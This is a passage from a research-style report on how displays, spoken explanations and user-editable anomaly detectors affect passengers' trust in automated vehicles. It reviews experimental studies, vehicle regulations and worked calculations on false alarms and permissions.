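| Display A | 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Display B | 3.8 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Display A raises trust by 0.5 in both cases, so it would score better in a study that counted higher trust as success, but it doesn't help users recognise the unreliable detector. Display B does help, but it lowers trust in that detector by 0.9, so it would appear to fail in an experiment that used only the unreliable detector. Beller's experiment with the symbol included automation of high and low reliability, but the Ulm experiments each used a single level.

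A large G doesn't prove that trust is at the right level, because people might distinguish between two detectors but still trust both too much. A trust rating of 3.8 can't be converted into a number of missed hazards to check this. Researchers can avoid the problem by asking participants for an estimate that can be compared with the car's actual performance, such as how many pedestrians out of 100 it would detect.

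In the 2021 simulation, Colley and colleagues asked a question of this kind about how far away the car could detect objects. The correct answer was 35 metres, and people estimated about 30 metres for moving objects and 35 for road signs. These estimates were fairly accurate, and the display made no significant difference to them. However, trust was significantly higher when the colours appeared on the windscreen than when the same information appeared on a tablet. A display can therefore affect trust without improving people's knowledge of the system.

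Where drivers can take control, researchers can also count how often they do so when the car needs help and when it doesn't. If a display makes drivers take over more often in both cases, they have become more cautious but no better at judging the car. Helldin's takeover times and the eye movements in *Automation Transparency* are closer to this kind of evidence than trust ratings are. Passengers in a driverless taxi can't take over, so researchers would have to ask them to predict when it will slow down or stop.

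Researchers should also measure trust after the system makes a mistake. Colley and colleagues cite work by Kraus and others, who found that high transparency could prevent trust from falling after a malfunction. Preventing that fall is useful if the malfunction was an isolated event, but if it reflects a common fault, trust ought to fall. A display that keeps trust high in that case makes it a poorer match for the system's reliability.

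### What none of the displays shows

These displays show which objects the car has detected and with how much certainty, but not what an anomaly detector has learned to treat as normal. This omission matters most for an object the network hasn't learned to classify. In the Ulm displays, a mattress in the lane would probably have no colour, like the road around it. The viewer couldn't tell whether the car had failed to detect the mattress, had detected it and classified it as harmless, or had flagged it as unfamiliar.

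An uncertainty bar is more like an anomaly score, since both reduce a situation to one quantity. But the bar gives no access to the reference set, so a driver who sees the bar fall in snow can't tell whether the set contains too few snowy roads.

A detector's notion of normal is also harder to check than a highlighted object. A driver can see whether a red patch covers a pedestrian by looking through the windscreen. To check whether today's fog resembles the fog in a collection of stored images, the driver would also need to see those images, which a display of the nearest normal examples provides.

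An experiment could test this with two versions of a detector, one with fog in its reference set and one without. People sitting in a parked car would study a selection of normal frames, then predict which new scenes would trigger an alarm. A comparison group would make the same predictions without seeing the frames. To find out whether people also trusted the car appropriately, the researchers would need recordings of how its driving network had performed in each scene.

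## Do explanations in words make passengers more willing to rely on the vehicle?

Passengers may want to know why the car has stopped, which a display can't explain by colouring a pedestrian red. Researchers have tested spoken and written explanations for this purpose, and some have let people ask the car their own questions.

### What people ask

For *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025), Molaei, Robert and Banovic showed 17 licensed drivers six half-minute videos filmed through a windscreen. Two drives were uneventful, two ended in a near-crash and two in a crash. After each video, the drivers typed questions to the car. A researcher posing as the car answered from experts' notes on the scene, or replied that the information wasn't available.

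The team collected more than 300 questions and sorted them into five groups.

| What people wanted | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| To rebuild trust after an incident | 23.9% | Whether anyone was hurt |
| To learn what the car can do and how it works | 23.3% | How often it can detect road signs |
| To check their own theory of what happened | 18.5% | Whether rain had affected the braking |
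| To challenge a decision | 18.5% | Why it took so long to stop |
| To know the car's surroundings and condition | 15.5% | Whether the sensors were working |

People asked an average of three or four follow-up questions after each main question, although the uneventful drives prompted few questions or none.

An anomaly detector could help answer some of these questions. One person asked whether the light was good enough for the car to see, which depends partly on whether the reference set contains scenes in similar light. Others phrased orders as questions, asking the car to change its fallback by slowing down or by pulling over and stopping.

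The shares would probably differ on ordinary journeys, since four of the six videos showed a crash or near-crash. The videos also came from cars with human drivers, though the researchers told people that the cars drove themselves. In one crash, the driver had been rummaging in the glove compartment. People were therefore questioning mistakes that an automated car might never make.

In a second experiment, Molaei and colleagues tested whether answers improve understanding. They divided 83 people into four groups and replaced the hidden researcher with a language model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. After each video, one group received no explanation, one read a written account of the incident, one could ask questions, and one could do both. The median scores on a quiz about the incidents were:

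- 56.7 with no explanation
- 58.3 with questions only
- 65.1 with the written account
- 65.1 with the account and questions

Being able to ask questions made no significant difference to these scores. People who had only the question box often didn't ask what they needed to know, and only 42% of their questions were about the incident. The model answered 95% of questions about the incident correctly, but its accuracy on questions about self-driving cars in general was only 61% in one group and 48% in the other. A newer model would probably do better, but the notes on each video would still not include what a particular car can handle.

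The videos themselves also strongly influenced what participants believed. Every participant wrongly answered that automated vehicles can't recognise a vehicle that has stopped in front of them, and none of the explanations corrected this belief.

In *Why Not Explain?*, Omeiza, Kollnig and colleagues likewise found that explanations that gave causes improved understanding among 101 people. Better understanding does not necessarily make people more willing to ride. Molaei and colleagues present better understanding as a route to acceptance, but they measured neither trust nor acceptance.

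### "Car is braking" or "Obstacle ahead"

In an early experiment, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014, *Why did my car just do that?*) measured people's opinion of the car. They asked 64 students to drive a simulated car for about half an hour. The car braked by itself when debris or a pedestrian suddenly appeared. About a second before it braked, three groups heard a voice announce what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), why ("Obstacle ahead"), or both. A fourth group heard nothing.

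Students who heard a reason gave the car a higher combined score for being intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable (24.3) than those who heard no reason (21.4). The paper describes these scores as averages of ten-point ratings, but they make sense only as sums, with a maximum of 40.

Students who heard only what the car was doing ran over the edge of the road most often, 2.8 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for those who also heard the reason. Koo and colleagues suggest that announcing the braking without the reason encouraged drivers to leave everything to the car, including the steering, which was still their job. Running over the road edge was the only one of six measures of safe driving that differed significantly between the groups, so the difference may be due to chance. The paper also reports that hearing both the action and the reason made drivers anxious, but the printed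 scores show the opposite if the scale works as the paper describes.

A passenger in a driverless taxi does not have to keep the car in its lane, so only the students' opinion of the car is relevant. Their opinion favours giving a reason, provided that the reason is correct and arrives in time. Lionel Robert, who also worked on the study of passengers' questions, says in DBusiness' *Trust in autonomous cars increases when vehicles explain actions before executing* that explanations build trust only if people hear them before the car acts. That is difficult after an anomaly alarm, because the car may have to brake at once. The people who questioned the car after a crash may have satisfied their curiosity without regaining any trust.

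### When the explanation is wrong

Koo and colleagues' messages were always correct. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of incorrect explanations. They recruited 232 people in the United States, with an average age of 24, for an online experiment using driving simulator videos. Each person watched nine short drives three times, and only the car's explanation changed between viewings of the same drive. People heard the explanation and could also read it on the dashboard.

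| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example, as the car brakes for a pedestrian | Braking for a pedestrian | Braking for a cyclist | Merging right for a cyclist |
| Comfort in relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving ability | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

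The first three ratings run from 0 to 10. For the last, people chose between the car and themselves. The paper multiplies the result by ten to match the other scales, so a score of 3.65 means people chose the car 36.5% of the time. All the differences between the three versions are statistically significant. They were also consistent across the 24 scenes analysed, which exclude three in which the car drove imperfectly.

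People were unsurprisingly less satisfied with a wrong explanation, but the fall in confidence is more revealing. Their confidence in the car's driving fell by about 1.5 points when they heard "cyclist" instead of "pedestrian", although they had watched the car brake correctly.

Whether that is a mistake depends on what generates the sentence. If the same network identifies the pedestrian for both the driving and the explanation, a wrong word is evidence of a fault that could affect the driving on another day. If a separate language model writes the sentence, the error may have nothing to do with the driving. A passenger can't tell which system made the error. Kaufman and colleagues suggest separate indicators for the state of the driving and explanation systems, but warn that these could mislead people if the two systems are connected.

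### How harm changes the effect

Ha and colleagues studied explanations and perceived risk together in 2020. Kaufman and colleagues cite that work as one of their reasons for examining the danger of each scene, which they did in two ways that are easy to confuse.

The first was perceived harm. After the accurate version, people rated the risk of harm in the scene from 0 to 10, and also how difficult it would be to drive. For each extra point of average perceived harm, comfort fell by 0.43 and the share of people choosing the car fell by about 7 percentage points. Each extra point of difficulty raised that share by about 6 percentage points, perhaps because people doubted that they could do better themselves in a difficult scene. Harmful scenes also tended to be difficult, so the two effects often opposed each other.

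A wrong reason lowered comfort less in scenes that people considered more harmful. This may be because comfort was already low in those scenes and could not fall as far.

The second measure was whether the car would have crashed if it had done what it announced, and it applied only to the version in which the car announced the wrong action. When the car would have crashed, satisfaction was 0.46 lower and confidence in the driving 0.45 lower than after a harmless error of the same kind. Comfort was 0.38 lower. The paper's discussion treats that difference as established, but it could be due to chance.

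For an alarm, this means that the seriousness of errors matters as well as their frequency. Calling a van a bus is a less serious error than announcing a turn into traffic.

### Would silence be better?

Kaufman and colleagues conclude that cars should perhaps give no explanations unless their makers are confident that the explanations are accurate. The experiment can't show how accurate they need to be, because nobody watched the drives without an explanation. Suppose comfort without one is C₀, and a share e of explanations give the wrong reason. If errors don't affect how people judge the correct explanations, average comfort with explanations is:

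4.59 − 1.11e

Here 1.11 is the difference between 4.59 and 3.48. Silence gives higher comfort once the share of errors exceeds:

e = (4.59 − C₀) / 1.11

Explanations would be worthwhile until about 35% of them were wrong if C₀ were 4.2, but only until about 8% were wrong if it were 4.5. One extra group would have shown which value is closer.

The experiment also made errors unusually prominent. Two-thirds of the explanations were wrong, and people saw the same drive three times with different wording, which encouraged comparison. Even so, their general trust in automated vehicles did not change significantly from beginning to end. Only their sense of understanding why such vehicles make decisions got worse. The errors seem to have damaged people's opinion of that particular car more than their attitude to automated vehicles in general.

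### Anxiety in the Oxford simulator

In *A transparency paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) tested whether a car should hide small errors from its passengers. At the University of Oxford, 39 people wore virtual-reality headsets and took three rides of about four minutes each. The car described its surroundings and explained its actions aloud.

On one ride the descriptions were vague, which hid any mistakes in what the car had recognised. A pedestrian was a "road user", anything from a bicycle to a car was a "vehicle", and a red light was a "traffic sign". The other two rides used specific words. On one of them, 1 of the 22 explanations was wrong, which the researchers describe as a 5% error rate. On the other, 12 of the 24 were wrong. For example, the car mistook a pedestrian for a cyclist or a green traffic light for one that was switched off. On all three rides the car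 obeyed traffic rules and avoided collisions.

During the ride, people could press a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe. Afterwards they rated their feelings from 1 to 7.

| | Vague | Specific, 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

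Passengers were significantly more anxious on the ride with many errors than on either of the others. On that ride they also felt less safe than on the ride with one error, and were keener to take over than on the ride with vague explanations. Feelings of safety and anxiety barely differed between the ride with vague explanations and the ride with one error. The abstract of the preprint, *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024), nevertheless reports that passengers felt safer with the specific explanations when errors were few, a claim dropped from the published version.

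The researchers also used a different route through the simulated town for each kind of explanation. They varied the order of the rides, but differences between the routes could still have caused some of the difference in anxiety.

### Is the anxiety a cost?

If we consider only what the car did, the anxiety seems to have had only drawbacks. The errors were designed to be harmless, and a passenger in a fully automated car can't take over anyway. One person wanted to look at the buildings but felt obliged to watch the road. If anxious people go back to driving themselves, and drive worse than the car would have, hearing about the errors has made them less safe.

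But the passengers didn't know that the errors were harmless, and it is sensible to be uneasy about a car that confuses pedestrians with cyclists and can't recognise a green light. Omeiza and colleagues point out that road users who look alike can move in different ways, so a wrong label could lead to a poor manoeuvre in more complicated traffic. In the Uber crash, the car kept changing its label for the pedestrian, which affected its prediction of her path.

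The ride with a single error supports this second interpretation, since people reacted to repeated errors but not to a single one. Calibrated trust would produce much the same reaction. However, the researchers' example of an error on that ride is a car described as a van, which some passengers may not have noticed or cared about.

By contrast, the calm felt on the ride with vague explanations shows little about how well the car recognised its surroundings. One passenger felt less anxious because the general words were correct, which suggested that the car understood its surroundings better. But "road user" is correct whether the car has recognised a pedestrian or mistaken one for a cyclist, so a car with a much worse vision system would have sounded equally competent.

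As with the displays, telling the two interpretations apart would require a test that varies the car's reliability, for example by adding a ride on which recognition errors sometimes make it brake late. Until someone runs that test, the high anxiety on the worst ride is better seen as reasonable than as a reason to conceal errors, because passengers had no grounds to assume that a car with such poor recognition was safe.

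### Trust, acceptance and use

The people in these experiments at most stated how much they trusted the vehicle or whether they would choose it. None of them had to decide whether to get into a real car. Actual use also depends on things like the fare and the waiting time.

Kaufman and colleagues' results show that even stated trust and stated acceptance can diverge. People who trusted automated vehicles more at the start were more comfortable relying on the car. The correlation was 0.52, so initial trust accounts for about 27% (0.52 squared) of the differences in comfort between people. For the choice between relying on the car and taking control, the correlation was 0.30, so initial trust accounts for only 9% of the differences. A rise in trust may therefore produce a much smaller rise in acceptance.

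Surveys that measure only trust have the same limitation. In a chapter of *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), Kaufman uses machine learning to predict young adults' trust from their personal traits, their driving habits and the risks and benefits they expect. Such a model can identify who is likely to be sceptical, but not whether they would refuse a ride. *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* describes an online experiment with better questions, in which 281 participants rated their trust and their intention to use the vehicle separately after hearing a rational explanation, an emotional one or none. However, stated intentions still don't show whether participants would actually use the vehicle.

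The driverless taxi rides in Guangzhou were closer to actual use, and passengers' trust rose after the first ride even when a cover hid the display. But researchers arranged those rides, so the results don't show who would have booked one. Booking records do show who booked, but they omit people who refuse to ride.

A taxi company could test explanations directly by assigning passengers at random to cars with or without spoken reasons, then counting how many book again. The effect might be small. Suppose 60% of passengers normally return and good explanations raise this to 62%. By the usual rule of thumb, the number of passengers needed in each group is:

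n = 16 × 0.61 × 0.39 / 0.02² ≈ 9,500

Here 0.61 is the average return rate, 0.39 is one minus that rate, and 0.02 is the difference to detect. A large taxi fleet could recruit that many passengers, but a university laboratory could not. The fleet's operator could also count how often passengers press the stop button or call for help, which would show whether the explanations reassure them during the ride.

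### From wrong explanations to unwelcome alarms

The explanations in these experiments came from researchers' scripts or simulated recognition errors, and none of the experiments used an anomaly detector. Applying the results to a detector's alarms is therefore an inference, better supported for wrong alarms than for frequent ones.

In altered weather, about 72% of SelfOracle's alarms came when the car was not about to crash or leave the road. If a car announced "danger ahead" at every alarm, passengers would hear a wrong reason more often than on the worst ride in Oxford. Many would conclude that the car drives badly, even if it handled the rain well.

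The announcement "Unfamiliar weather" would be true for many of the same alarms, but it might still worry people. A passenger who hears it every few minutes could fairly ask why the company sends the car out in such weather, which a vaguer announcement would not prompt them to ask. The company could then test how well the car drives in rain and, if the results are good, add rainy scenes to the reference set.

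A car's announcement of what it is doing can also be more reliable than its explanation of why the detector raised an alarm. "Slowing down" is almost always correct, but "slowing for debris" is wrong if the score rose because of a shadow. Kaufman and colleagues advise designers to get the action right before the reason. In a taxi, designers could follow this advice by always announcing the action and adding a reason only when other sensors confirm it. They would need more caution with a car whose driver still has to steer, because drivers in Koo and colleagues' simulator kept their lane worst when the car announced only "Car is braking."

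Leaving out the reason also has drawbacks. The students who heard no reason for the braking thought less of the car, although the obstacles were plain to see. An anomaly may not be visible to the passenger, who then can't tell whether a taxi that slows on an apparently empty road without explanation is cautious or faulty.

There is less evidence on frequency, because none of these experiments varied how often the car gave a correct explanation. On the Oxford ride with a single error, the car spoke about once every twelve seconds, and 4 of the 39 passengers complained of repetition. Few complained, but the ride lasted only four minutes. A daily commuter might be less patient, particularly if the car braked slightly with every announcement.

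Manufacturers therefore have a commercial reason to reduce alarms and keep the remaining ones vague. A higher alarm threshold would make the ride smoother and give passengers fewer errors to notice, so passengers could accept the vehicle more readily even though its detector missed more hazards.

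## Who should be allowed to change what the detector treats as normal?

Manufacturers have a commercial interest in fewer alarms, which is a reason to let the people in the vehicle see what the detector treats as normal, and perhaps change it. But a change can also endanger people outside the vehicle, who have no access to its settings.

### What users could gain

Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* that the users of an autonomous vehicle may have little insight into its decisions and no hope of contesting them, even when those decisions could injure them. People who bear a risk have some claim to a say in it, but a passenger can't consent to risk on behalf of a nearby cyclist. A passenger's consent is therefore a much better reason to make the car more cautious than to make it less cautious. An operator's consent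 counts for more in an empty quarry, where a ground robot that misses a hazard will mostly damage the operator's own property.

Users' local knowledge is also valuable, though it doesn't by itself justify silencing an alarm. The commuter from the foggy valley could mark the place and supply recordings for engineers to test the driving network on. A quarry operator could do more of the testing, because the site is small and staff can place obstacles there to see how the robot responds.

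The most practical argument for letting drivers silence some alarms is that drivers who hear too many nuisance alarms may stop paying attention or switch the whole system off. But a driver who switches off the assistance knows that they have to do the driving. If they silence the fog alarm instead, the car keeps driving in the same fog with one warning fewer. A quieter sound or a gentler fallback would reduce the annoyance and leave the warning in place.

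Showing users the detector's reference set might also make manufacturers more accountable, because they would have to answer for what the set leaves out. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) adopts the view that being accountable means explaining one's actions, and that nobody can share this duty. Letting users edit the set could make manufacturers less accountable, since the manufacturer could blame the owner's edits and the owner could blame the manufacturer for allowing them.

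### Seeing without changing

Accountability requires only the ability to inspect the detector. Part of the argument from consent also requires only inspection, because people who know what the detector can't handle can decline the ride. Kuznietsov and colleagues similarly suggest that the remedy for users' lack of power may be explanations that calibrate their trust, not just a way to intervene.

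Inspecting the detector doesn't change its alarms, so inspection avoids most of the objections to adjustment, but it still carries risks. Street scenes contain faces and number plates, which the manufacturer would have to blur. Kuznietsov and colleagues also warn that some road users may try to exploit autonomous vehicles. Someone who could browse the whole reference set might learn what the detector overlooks, so it may be safer to show users only a selection of frames.

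IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, rates transparency to users on a scale from 0 to 5. Level 1 requires a manual, level 2 requires interactive training material, and level 3 requires a brief explanation, on request, of what the system has just done. At level 4 the user can ask what the system would do in a given situation, and at level 5 the system explains its behavior continuously and adapts the explanations to the user's needs. With a level 4 function, a driver could find out whether a particular foggy scene would trigger an alarm, but no level requires that the driver be able to change what triggers one.

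### Settings that drivers can already change

Many cars let the driver set the forward-collision warning to sound earlier or later. The setting works like a detector's threshold, since a later warning means fewer nuisance alarms but less time to brake. Drivers can understand it because they know what "later" means on the road, whereas an anomaly score doesn't translate into metres or seconds.

The rules are stricter for functions that brake the car. Under the EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019, drivers can switch off emergency braking only through a sequence of actions, and it must be on again the next time the car starts. Speed assistance, which helps drivers keep to the limit, must also come back on at each start. Drivers must be able to silence emergency braking's audible warnings easily, but doing so must not disable anything else.

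*UN Regulation No 171*, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. Many countries outside Europe also apply UNECE's vehicle rules. The table shows some of the limits that the regulation, as adopted in 2024, places on settings in ordinary cars.

| Setting | What the driver may do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
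| Speed | Set a maximum speed | The car may not offer a standing offset above the speed limits it detects |
| Following distance | Use a gap of under two seconds, where national law allows it | The car must display the setting, or give notice at first use that the gap is under two seconds |
| Signal for a new speed limit | Silence its sound or vibration permanently | The car must still display the limit |
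| The whole system | Switch it off at any time | The system must be off at the start of each journey |
| Emergency braking | No setting in this regulation | The system must not suppress it while assisting the driver |

The rule on speed lets a driver choose a speed for one road while watching it, but not give the car a standing instruction to exceed every limit it meets. Editing a reference set is also a standing instruction, because marking one foggy frame as normal can silence alarms in fog the driver has never seen. The regulation also lets a driver override the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator. The commuter could do this each morning without changing the detector for the next driver.

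Tesla's rolling stops are a closer precedent, because drivers chose how the car would behave at a junction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed, describes a function that let cars roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour. The driver had to enable it in the profile settings of the Full Self-Driving beta. It then worked only if visibility was sufficient, every road at the junction had a limit of 30 miles per hour or less, and the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. According to The Drive's *Tesla Recalls 54000 Cars With FSD Beta for Rolling Through Stop Signs*, the "Average" profile enabled it, as did the boldest profile, "Assertive".

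After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla decided to recall 53,822 vehicles and disable the rolling-stop function for everyone with a software update. It knew of no collisions or injuries caused by rolling stops. Tesla had set limits on the function, but several of them relied on the car's own perception, so a car that failed to detect a cyclist could have rolled through as if the junction were empty. The recall treated the function as a defect in the car even though drivers had chosen to use it.

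Taking the choice away from drivers doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. Fortune (2023) reported that a year later Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles because the system could act unsafely around junctions, for example by driving straight on from a turn-only lane.

### What the rules covered in late 2026

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. The rules have two parallel versions. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve each type of vehicle before sale. The Global Technical Regulation is for countries that write the requirements into their own law, including those where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

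Neither version was yet binding in late 2026. According to a United Nations notification (2026), Regulation 185 will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of 30 July 2026, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. For the other version, each country must go through its own process and may adopt all, part or none of it, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

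The UN Regulation and the Global Technical Regulation (GTR) on automated driving systems both require a safety case, which consists of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is safe. The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The rules rely more on safety cases, safety management and monitoring after sale than on fixed tests, according to session reports in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that indexes regulators' documents. A user-adjustable detector might fit these rules, but the manufacturer would have to show that the car stays safe under every setting a user could choose. Published summaries of the rules mention no procedure for user changes to a learned detector, so it is unclear how an authority would treat such changes.

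Regulators are still debating much simpler user powers, such as asking an automated vehicle to hand over control. GlobalAutoRegs lists proposals on these requests from autumn 2026 by Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety council. In a vehicle that needs no fallback driver, the handover would begin only if the system could confirm that the person was available to drive. Regulators who set conditions on these requests are unlikely to let users change the detector without restrictions.

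Existing law in the EU, the UK and the US doesn't settle the question either:

- **EU:** The European Commission (2022) laid down type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, and an amendment by the European Commission (2026) followed in March 2026. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds little directly. It exempts type-approved vehicles from most of its duties for high-risk systems and tells the Commission to take those duties into account when it writes vehicle rules.
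- **UK:** The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company answerable for how an authorised self-driving feature drives. While the feature is engaged, the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for many driving offences. The government had planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.
- **US:** NHTSA's guidance on automated driving is voluntary. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agency is collecting comments on an update until July 2027, on topics that include safety cases, remote assistance and the design of controls. NHTSA can still press a manufacturer to withdraw a particular setting, as it did with the rolling stops.

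An older UK law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, comes closest to addressing an owner who edits a detector. It lets an insurer limit or exclude cover for an insured person's own injuries or losses if the accident resulted directly from a software alteration that the policy forbids and that the person made or knew about. The Act does not specify whether editing a reference set through an official menu counts as a software alteration. None of these laws deals specifically with a user who changes what a learned detector treats as normal.

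### Testing a detector after a change

An authority approves a system on evidence from tests of a particular version. A document on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, describes regulated safety systems as not learning on the road. Retraining creates a new version, which needs new validation and assessment and reaches cars through a controlled update.

A manufacturer might call a driver's correction a setting, like following distance, rather than retraining, because adding a frame to PatchCore's memory bank doesn't change the neural network. But whatever it is called, if the change can remove an alarm, earlier tests no longer show how often the detector misses hazards.

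New tests would need a lot of evidence. Suppose an engineer wants to be 95% confident that a change makes the detector miss fewer than 1 in 100 of the hazards it used to catch. If the true share were exactly 1 in 100, the chance of seeing no new miss in n independent tests would be:

0.99ⁿ

This falls below 5% only when n reaches 299. The engineer therefore needs about 300 different hazards that the original detector catches, a collection no driver has, and the changed detector must catch them all.

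The manufacturer could instead test some changes in advance and offer them as a menu, with options such as valley fog or red road surfaces. Letting users combine ten options freely would require testing 2¹⁰, or 1,024, detectors, while limiting them to one option at a time would require testing 11, including the original. A Dutch proposal from October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, might make such a menu easier to maintain. Authorities would assess how a company manages its AI, including how it controls changes, and would not have to reapprove every model update.

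A menu of tested options would also make it easier to assign blame, because the manufacturer would have vouched for each one. With free editing, the manufacturer could try to blame the owner for a crash, even though the owner couldn't have foreseen what the edit would do. The rolling-stop recall suggests that regulators may reject this excuse for a function the manufacturer supplied, but a recall doesn't determine who pays compensation.

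### A design that can only add alarms

A bounded design could avoid much of this testing. On every frame, the car runs a certified detector that never changes and a second one that the user can edit. The car responds if either raises an alarm, so the user can add alarms but can't remove the certified detector's. For example, someone worried about animals on a country road could make their own detector more sensitive there.

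Suppose the certified detector flags 0.1% of normal frames and the user's flags 0.2%. The share that at least one of them flags is:

combined share = 0.1% + 0.2% − share that both flag

If the certified detector falsely flags 0.1% of frames and the user's detector falsely flags 0.2%, together they falsely flag between 0.2% and 0.3%. The share is lowest when the user's detector flags every frame that the certified one flags, and highest when they never flag the same frame. At one check a second, the car would have between 7.2 and 10.8 false alarms an hour, compared with 3.6 from the certified detector alone.

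Adding the user's detector to the certified one can't increase misses, because the pair misses a hazard only when both detectors do. If the certified detector misses 10 of 100 hazards and the user's misses 30, together they miss at most 10. If their errors were independent, they would miss 10% × 30%, or 3 in 100. Two detectors that share an encoder will probably miss many of the same hazards, so the real figure may be closer to 10.

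The car has to raise an alarm when either detector does, rather than average their scores. Suppose a mattress scores 1.2 times the threshold on the certified detector and 0.4 times the threshold on the user's. The average is 0.8 times the threshold, so the user's detector would cancel the certified detector's alarm. Taking the larger of the two ratios keeps the alarm.

The guarantee also assumes that the second detector neither delays the certified one nor weakens its fallback. It covers the alarms but not how people respond to them. A driver who hears up to three times as many false alarms may start to ignore the certified detector's alarms too, so the car should give alarms from the user's detector a different sound.

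This design doesn't help the commuter, because it blocks the change that would stop the fog alarm. A driver with a steering wheel can still override each slowdown while watching the road, but a taxi passenger can only report the problem and wait for the manufacturer to test and release a change.

### Why extra stops also carry risk

More alarms do not always make a car safer. A car that brakes when the road ahead is clear may surprise the driver behind, and one that stops in its lane can block an ambulance. UNECE Regulation 171 requires braking to remain manageable for surrounding traffic unless safety demands more. A Chinese standard that becomes mandatory for new vehicle types in July 2027 also limits where an automated car may stop. According to GlobalAutoRegs, if a driver fails to take over, the car should try to stop at the roadside, out of the way of traffic. It may stop in its lane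 if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe.

In the example above, the user's detector adds between 3.6 and 7.2 false alarms an hour. Suppose the car brakes at each one and is hit from behind once in every 100,000 times. A single car would then be hit about once in 14,000 to 28,000 hours of driving, and a fleet of 1,000 taxis that each drove ten hours a day would have one such collision every 1.4 to 2.8 days.

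The extra alarms may still be worthwhile if they prevent more collisions than they cause. If braking for a real hazard has a one-in-ten chance of preventing a collision, and the collisions are equally serious, the break-even share q of extra alarms that must be warranted is:

q = (1 / 100,000) / (1 / 10) = 1 / 10,000

At the rates above, the user's detector would have to catch one hazard every 1,400 to 2,800 hours that the certified detector missed. The collision rates are invented, and a manufacturer would need to measure the real ones for each fallback. A warning sound or slight slowing would probably cause fewer collisions than a full stop, so either is a better response when only the user's detector raises an alarm.

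### Permissions, previews, logs and resets

The right permissions depend on a person's role. Omeiza and colleagues distinguish passengers, who have no part in driving, from auxiliary drivers, who may have to help. Some remote staff only send information to the vehicle, while others drive it. The table shows permissions that would follow from the arguments above.

| Person | Inspect | Add alarms | Remove alarms |
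|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger in a driverless taxi | Yes, a selection of frames | No, but can report a problem | No |
| Driver of a car with driver assistance | Yes | Yes, up to a limit | No, but can override a single slowdown |
| Remote operator | Yes | Yes, for one vehicle at a time | No |
| Operator of a robot on a closed site | Yes | Yes | Yes, after tests with staged hazards |
| Manufacturer's engineer | Yes | Yes, through a tested update | Yes, through a tested update |

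Permissions keep out people who lack the knowledge or the right to make a change, but a driver with permission can still make a bad one. To catch some of these mistakes, the car could run the edited detector on recorded drives and show the new alarms before the edit takes effect. If edits can only add alarms, ordinary drives are enough for this test, because the edits can't cause more missed anomalies. The car could reject any edit that makes the detector flag more than 0.2% of normal frames. In 10,000 independent frames, a detector at exactly that rate would flag about 20, give or take four or five. Real frames aren't independent, so the car would need recordings from many different drives to get a reliable estimate.

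Logging edits helps investigators find a bad one, though it doesn't prevent it. Omeiza and colleagues describe a scenario from the International Telecommunication Union in which an unoccupied self-driving car hits a girl called Molly with no witnesses, so investigators would depend on the car's records. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* reports that the new UN rules include a system that stores data from around safety-related events. Such data might not reveal that the owner had edited the detector weeks earlier. The car should therefore also log who made each edit and when, which version was running, and which detector raised each alarm.

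A reset limits how long a bad edit can last. Cars could undo edits at each start, as rules already require for changes to emergency braking. This suits shared cars, because the next driver may not expect the extra braking caused by someone else's edit. An owner who drives alone might resent restoring the same edit every morning. The car could store edits under each driver's name and load them only when that driver confirms them. A robot used on a closed site, where the operator may have removed alarms, should return to its certified settings whenever it leaves.
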